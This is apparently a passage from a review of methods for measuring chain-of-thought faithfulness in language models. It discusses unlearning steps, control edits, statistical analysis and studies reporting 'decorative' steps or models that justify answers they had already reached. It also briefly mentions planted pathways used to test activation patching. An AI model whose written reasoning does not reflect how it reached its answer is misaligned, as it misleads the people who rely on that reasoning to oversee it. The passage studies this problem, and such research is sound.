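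This is moderately reassuring, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also replaced all the values at a layer. But the check can miss nearly all misleading successes when each unit stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged at most 2.6% of these cases, compared with 80–94% when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. Liu and Chen also used short sentences, whereas a patched step in a chain can affect many later tokens that the model writes itself.

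The risk is greater when an experimenter uses an optimiser to find the patch that best produces the expected answer. When the planted pathways were the kind that pushes units out of range, 81–100% of the successes found this way on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Experimenters who patch reasoning steps should therefore prefer activations copied whole from a real run.

### Unlearning a step from the weights

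Text editing and patching don't remove what the model learned in training, which is stored in numbers called weights. If a step states a fact, the model may still recover that fact from its weights. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights instead.

In one test, researchers split a model's chain into sentences. For each sentence, they train the model for five rounds to make that sentence's content words less likely, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on four unrelated steps. They then ask the original question without a chain. If the answer changes, they conclude that the step reflected knowledge behind the model's answer.

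They use two checks on the unlearning. Efficacy is the proportional fall in the step's probability, from p to p*:

Efficacy = (p − p*) / p

Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset whose answers stay the same. In the experiments, average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72% and average specificity from 95% to 99.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Their main measure, FF-HARD, counts a chain as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. FF-SOFT scores a single step by how far unlearning it lowers the probability of the original answer.

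Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four question sets, Tutek and colleagues found 22–71% of chains faithful by FF-HARD. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, this rate was higher than the one they got by adding a mistake to the chain. They suggest that text editing may underestimate faithfulness, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude the opposite. The two results don't directly conflict, because unlearning tests something different from text editing.

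Tutek and colleagues ask the model for its answer without a chain, and include only questions that it answers the same way with and without one. Their method therefore tests whether a step describes knowledge that the model uses when it writes no chain. It can't show that the model read the step while answering. It also excludes problems where the chain changed the answer, which are the ones where the model most likely relies on the text. For example, a model that can solve the pen question only by writing out the sum would give no usable result.

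They also found a correlation of 0.935 between efficacy and FF-HARD, which they take as a sign that chains are generally faithful. But more intensive unlearning also changes the model more, so it might change more answers regardless of what the step contained.

### Unlearning irrelevant and shuffled text

*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility with two controls, the weight-based equivalents of control edits in text. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another question's chain. In the other, it unlearned the target step with its words in random order.

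The table gives the average share of chains that counted as faithful across the same four question sets.

| Llama 3 model | Target step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| 8B | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| 70B | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

In the 8B model, unlearning irrelevant sentences changed 61% as many answers as unlearning the real steps. For example, the model had chosen eyeglasses as the object that refracts light, but its answer changed after it unlearned a sentence about things taking years or decades to decompose.

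The irrelevant sentences had only 11% of the original method's efficacy on the real steps, so most of the changed answers in this control can't be due to the model forgetting the step.

This can happen even though specificity was mostly above 95% in the controls too, because FF-HARD gives each chain many chances to count as faithful. Suppose a chain has five steps, and unlearning any one of them changes an unrelated answer 3% of the time. If those changes were independent, 14% of chains would count as faithful by accident. The method also checks the answer after each of the five training rounds, which adds chances. This would help explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that longer chains had higher scores in both the original test and the controls.

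Mitsuhashi and colleagues correct the original score by subtracting the control score, which leaves 14.2 points for the 8B model with irrelevant steps as the control. This makes the same assumptions as subtracting the effect of a control edit in text. The effects of content and disturbance may not add up here, because a chain can count as faithful only once. If the two changed answers independently, the content effect would be about 18 points. Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences may change the weights more than others, and that a model may infer a step's meaning from its shuffled words. The shuffled control could therefore remove some of the content it is meant to preserve.

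For the 70B model, the corrected score is only about 2 points, and on one question set the controls changed more answers than the real steps did. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer. Poorly tuned unlearning could also explain the result, since they reused the 8B model's training settings.

These controls also matter for comparisons between unlearning and text editing. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score higher on one measure of faithfulness and then checked the others. Training on text-based measures raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning score usually raised the text-based ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of measure are positively linked.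 The scores could rise together because both depend on the content of the steps, or because training made the model less certain of its answers. Repeating the comparison with irrelevant-step controls would help distinguish these explanations.

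## Analysing the results and reading a change or its absence

Some answers change when the model is run again with no edit, and others would change if almost any line were deleted. A count of changed answers therefore means little until the experimenter compares it with the counts from the controls.

### A worked example

The following data are invented. An experimenter tests one calculation in each of 200 chains, one chain per problem. The model can't solve any of the problems without a chain, and the chains end before stating the answer. The model answers once from the original chain and once in each of four conditions.

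| Condition | Changed answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no edit | 6 | 3% |
| Paraphrase of the target step | 14 | 7% |
| Deletion of a matched irrelevant step | 22 | 11% |
| Deletion of the target step | 50 | 25% |

Deleting the irrelevant step is the closest control because it also leaves a line missing. The estimated effect is therefore 25% − 11% = 14 percentage points. It would be 18 points with the paraphrase as the baseline and 22 with the plain rerun.

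The experimenter made both deletions, separately, in every chain, so each chain falls into one of four groups:

| | Changed after target deletion | Unchanged after target deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Changed after control deletion | 14 | 8 |
| Unchanged after control deletion | 36 | 142 |

Only the 44 chains that responded differently to the two deletions help to compare them. Let b = 36 be the chains that changed only after the target deletion, c = 8 those that changed only after the control, and n = 200. Then:

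Difference = (b − c)/n = 28/200 = 0.14

Standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(44 − 3.92)/200 = 0.032

95% interval = 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.032, or about 8 to 20 points

McNemar's test calculates how often the 44 chains would split at least this unevenly if each were equally likely to fall on either side. The statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c) = 784/44 = 17.8, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about once in 40,000 experiments. Ignoring the pairing and treating the deletions as tests on two separate sets of chains would widen the interval slightly, to about 7 to 21 points.

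We can't conclude that the model relied on the step in all 36 chains, because noise and disturbance can also change the answer under one edit alone. They did so in the 8 chains where the answer changed only after the irrelevant deletion. If they do so equally often under either edit, they also account for about 8 of the 36.

### Rerun noise and repeated tests

A chain can have a high rerun rate even if the model usually gives the same answer. If it answers 81 in 90% of runs and 64 in the rest, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. One changed answer from such a chain is very weak evidence. Subtracting the control removes most of this noise from the average, since it affects both deletions, but doesn't show which chains changed because of the noise. To draw a conclusion about a particular chain, the experimenter has to run each version many times.

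The calculation above also assumes that the 200 results are independent, which would not hold if several chains came from the same problem. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, drew three chains for each problem, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole problems.

Testing many steps also makes a false alarm more likely. If an experimenter independently tests ten irrelevant steps at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look important. *ICE* (2026), which gives a preliminary method for chains, compares deletions with random baselines and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the steps judged important. A random baseline is easier to build than a matched one, but the randomly chosen steps may themselves matter.

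### If the control was too gentle

The interval of 8 to 20 points accounts only for chance variation, not for the possibility that deleting the calculation disrupted the text more than deleting the irrelevant step did, for example because a later line refers to "that total".

In the invented data, the control deletion changed 8 points more answers than the rerun, which is an estimate of the disturbance it caused. If the target deletion caused twice as much disturbance, 16 points, the extra disturbance would account for 8 of the 14 points and the content for only 6. At 2.75 times as much, the extra disturbance would account for all 14. These figures assume that the two effects do not interact, as in the decomposition given earlier.

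The 14 points are then an upper estimate of the content effect. Testing more chains would narrow the interval around 14 but would not improve the control. The experimenter can report the 2.75 with the result so that readers can judge whether a mismatch that large is plausible.

### What each pattern of results permits

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The target edit changes many more answers than a well-matched control | The model probably relied on the step's content |
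| The target edit and the control change about equally many answers, well above the rerun | None about the step, because disturbance may explain both counts |
| The target edit changes no more answers than the rerun, and the model can answer without a chain | None about the step, because the model may have ignored the whole chain |
| The target edit changes no more answers than the rerun, and the model needs the chain | The model can do without this step when it has the others, but may still have used it |
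| Deleting one copy of a result changes little, but deleting every copy changes many more answers than a matched control | The model needs the result and can get it from more than one place |
| A false step leads to the answer it implies | The model followed the step, though it may not have needed it |
| A false step leads to scattered wrong answers | The edit did harm, but the model may not have used the false content |
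| The model corrects a false step and keeps its answer | The model read the step, but its reliance on the original remains unknown |

A result of "no difference" needs an interval as well. Suppose that, of 200 chains, 12 changed only after the target deletion and 10 only after the control. The difference is 1 percentage point, but the interval runs from about −4 to 6, so the data don't rule out a modest effect.

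### Why an answer can survive the loss of a step

Ablating a step can leave the answer unchanged for three reasons, even if the model used that step in its original run. The step's content may survive in another step, as the 96 does in the second line of the pen chain. The model may recompute the 96 by multiplying 12 by 8. Or it may reach the answer through an internal route that it did not use the first time.

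Zhai and colleagues deleted one step at a time from correct chains that four reasoning models produced on GSM8K and MATH-500. This changed the answer for 0.0% to 8.9% of steps, depending on the model and problem set, so more than 90% of steps were individually dispensable in every case. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* attributes the unchanged answers after its own single-step edits to this kind of redundancy.

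The rates do not show that the models ignored 90% of what they wrote, because when an earlier step is missing, the answer can be copied from the end of the chain. In a separate test on MATH-500, the last 5% of a chain from QwQ-32B was always enough to recover the answer, presumably because the ending states it. Zhai and colleagues also describe the answers after deletion as coming from "the judge", a term they use elsewhere for GPT-4o-mini, an outside model. If GPT-4o-mini gave these answers, the test shows what an outside model can recover from the damaged chain, not what the original model relied on.

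The percentages also depend on chain length. A chain with three indispensable steps scores 30% if it has ten steps and 5% if it has sixty. Zhai and colleagues give this as the reason three of their four models had lower rates on the harder problems. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, had a higher rate on the harder problems, with 8.3% on MATH-500 and 0% on GSM8K. Without a rerun of unedited chains, it is hard to say how many of the smaller rates are noise.

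In one study, researchers cut chains of thought short to find the earliest point at which the model could give the right answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for at least half of the chains. In one 86-step chain about the domain of a logarithm, the first step restated the problem and worked out the domain, and the other 85 repeated or questioned that result.

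However, this measure leaves out the model's answer with no chain, so where one step was enough, the model might have needed none. GPT-4o-mini usually needed more steps from the same chains. On MATH-500, 91% of a chain by Qwen3-30B-Thinking was redundant for Qwen3 itself, compared with 31% for GPT-4o-mini. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is good at reading its own style. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 can solve more of these problems unaided.

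### When the model recovers from an error

Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) studied recovery directly in *Schrödinger’s CoT*. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers one digit at a time, changed a number in one step and let the model continue. They sorted the continuations into four categories, labelling 60 by hand and using a language model to label all 3,072. The examples below apply these categories to a pen chain that begins "12 x 8 = 86".

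| Response | Example | By hand | By language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Wait, 12 x 8 = 96" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | "86 - 15 = 71. The answer is 71" | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | "12 x 8 = 86 + 10", then 81 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | "86 - 15 = 71. The answer is 81" | 13.3% | 6.0% |

An experimenter who looked only at final answers would count only follow-through as reliance, not correction, recovery or override, and would conclude that the model hardly uses its steps. Kang and colleagues regard recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it had already reached. They consider correction ambiguous, because the model might be using its chain carefully or explaining away a conflict with an answer it already had. They also note that a continuation written after an edit doesn't show how the model produced the original chain.

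Their last experiment comes closer to answering that question. It used the second addition in the chain, where the model might see "611 + 30 =" instead of "511 + 30 =". The model wrote the sum implied by the false number only 21.1% of the time. Kang and colleagues then replaced the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, with patterns recorded from unedited runs on other problems. The rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from edited runs, it was 14.7%, so replacing the patterns was not enough by itself to cause the rise.

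This is good evidence that the edit made the model rely less on the altered number than it normally would. If so, the ordinary text edit greatly understates reliance, because the model responded to the test by switching to another internal route. Activation patching also supports this explanation. False values inserted in the middle layers mostly produced the sum they implied, while those inserted in earlier layers mostly did not.

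Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the reverse, with text edits flipping more answers than patches. Perhaps a model that can add detects a wrong sum more readily than a wrong made-up name. Kang and colleagues studied an easy task and report that most other steps showed a weaker pattern or none, so the size of the effect may differ on other problems.

### Claims that most steps are decorative

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a score that allows for backup steps. They add small random amounts to the numbers in a step and ask for the answer immediately after it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

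TTS = ½ × (|N| + |S|)

The true-thinking score (TTS) is the average of N and S. Both measure how far altering a step lowers the probability of the model's original answer, N with the earlier steps intact and S with them altered. Suppose that altering "96 - 15 = 81" lowers the probability of 81 from 0.95 to 0.85 when the first line is correct, and from 0.75 to 0.15 when it is false. The score is ½ × (0.10 + 0.60) = 0.35, whereas a test that used only intact earlier steps would have measured an effect of 0.10.

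In a summary of the 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues call most steps decorative, meaning the model writes them without using them. In the current version, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's score 0.005 or less on MATH, a set of competition problems. On AIME, only 6.4% of the steps written by a 7-billion-parameter model scored above 0.3.

The score includes no control edit, but this matters less than usual because the score uses absolute values. Disturbance from an edit would usually raise it, so editing a step that scores near zero evidently caused little disturbance. Requiring an immediate answer is a more serious problem. Early in a long chain, the model may be unable to give the final answer whether the current step is right or wrong. The probability of that answer is then close to zero in both cases, and so is the score, even if every later step builds on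 this one. This would help explain why later steps score higher on average. Bogdan and colleagues' early-answering test had the same weakness.

A pruning experiment provides stronger support. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from chains by Nemotron3-Super-120B, and accuracy largely held up, while deleting the highest-scoring steps soon lowered it. Since the low-scoring steps were deleted together, they can't have been the only backups for one another. Much of the text is therefore dispensable on these problems, but the evidence doesn't show that the model made no use of it when writing the chain.

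Zhao and colleagues also found a direction in the model's activations that separates high-scoring from low-scoring steps. When the model had answered correctly despite an altered step, they pushed its activations along this direction. This made 14% to 60% of the answers wrong, compared with 2% to 22% for a random push. They conclude that the push made the model reason from the false step. But they counted any wrong answer, and it would have been more convincing to count only the answers that changed to the one implied by the false numbers.

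Basu and Chakraborty, whose paper was earlier titled *The illusion of reasoning*, make a broader claim about 16 commercial and open models. They measure necessity with the single-sentence deletions described in the first section, and sufficiency by showing the model each sentence alone and recording how often it gives the original answer. Their combined score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). In labelling film reviews positive or negative, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, which they call decorative reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini had 88.3% and 1.6%, which they call genuine reasoning.

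The study compares accuracy with and without a chain, which is its most useful control. On the film reviews, which the models could judge from the text alone, a chain made no difference to several models' accuracy or slightly reduced it. The comparison already shows that these models didn't need their chains there, so their low necessity scores add little.

The high scores look like a measurement error. With two possible labels, even a guessing model would match its original answer about half the time, so a sufficiency of 1.6% means o4-mini almost always gave either the opposite label or no readable label. The second seems much more likely. A model that returned nothing readable after every edit would score 100% for necessity and 0% for sufficiency, which is a perfect combined score. Shuffling the sentences changed 91% of o4-mini's answers, as it would if the same fault affected every edited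 prompt.

The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, which labelled only 3% of the reviews correctly without a chain of thought. Basu and Chakraborty tried three other prompts to rule out a formatting problem, and Kimi scored 0% with each. They conclude that it can't do the task without reasoning, but a score that far below chance suggests that the scoring program could not parse its replies. The 2% for mathematics, on which they base their "scaffolding" category, may have the same cause. Reading a few dozen raw replies would show whether parsing failed.

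Another reason for caution is that two studies disagree widely on how often deleting a single step changes the answer. On GSM8K, Basu and Chakraborty found that more than 91% of single deletions changed the answer in DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Zhai and colleagues found that none did in the full DeepSeek-R1 and 4.4% did in a version with 7 billion parameters. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

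In a smaller but more informative experiment, they wrote reviews with either a single cue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Conflicting cues raised necessity from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The models therefore seem much less "decorative" when the task contains less redundant information.

Saffarini's lower estimate, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, is that the chain does not drive the answer in roughly a fifth of trials across eleven models. Saffarini counts a trial towards this figure only if the answer stays the same after an error is inserted and the model can repeat the faulty reasoning when asked. This rules out a model that couldn't read the edit, but not one that read the error, silently corrected it and would have relied on the step if it had been true.

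### Whether influence fades along the chain

Researchers disagree about whether the later steps of a chain influence the answer less than the earlier ones or more.

 

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, claim that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little or do harm. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, logic puzzles and bracket matching, with 100 examples of each. They corrupt one step, remove everything after it and measure the model's margin, which is how strongly it prefers the right answer to the best wrong one:

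NLDD = 100 × (margin with the full chain − margin with the corrupted chain) / |margin with the full chain|

NLDD stands for normalized logit difference decay. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. Ye and colleagues first divide every margin by a model-specific constant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out when the score is calculated.

They sensibly discarded corruptions that changed the length by more than two tokens or raised perplexity too much. They also generated paraphrases as controls, but they report no scores for them in the text or tables.

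The "reasoning horizon" is the position with the highest average score, leaving out the first step. As a share of the chain, their published positions are:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 steps) | 75% | 63% | 75% |
| Bracket matching (12 steps) | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| Logic puzzles (16 steps) | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the peak is at the last step, so there are no later steps where influence could fade.

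The design also combines the effect of the false step with the effect of losing the rest of the chain, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge in part. Suppose the margin is 4 with the full chain, 1.5 when the chain stops after the correct step, and 1 when it stops after the corrupted one. The score is 75, but the corruption accounts for only 12.5 points of it. A control that cuts the chain after the unaltered step would separate the two effects. Without it, the results don't establish that reliance fades at a consistent point.

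Other evidence does suggest that models often need little of the text near the end. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each step and found that it often jumps to a high, stable value well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. Zhai and colleagues counted more than 90% of late steps as redundant, partly because their definition includes every step after the reasoning first becomes sufficient.

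These findings are compatible with the higher scores that Zhao and colleagues gave to late steps. A model that has already reached 81 doesn't need another line repeating the number, but it may still follow that line if someone changes the number to 82. Garcia found that corrupting answer lines did far more damage than removing them. So influence can seem to fade or grow along a chain depending on whether the experimenter removes the late steps or corrupts them.
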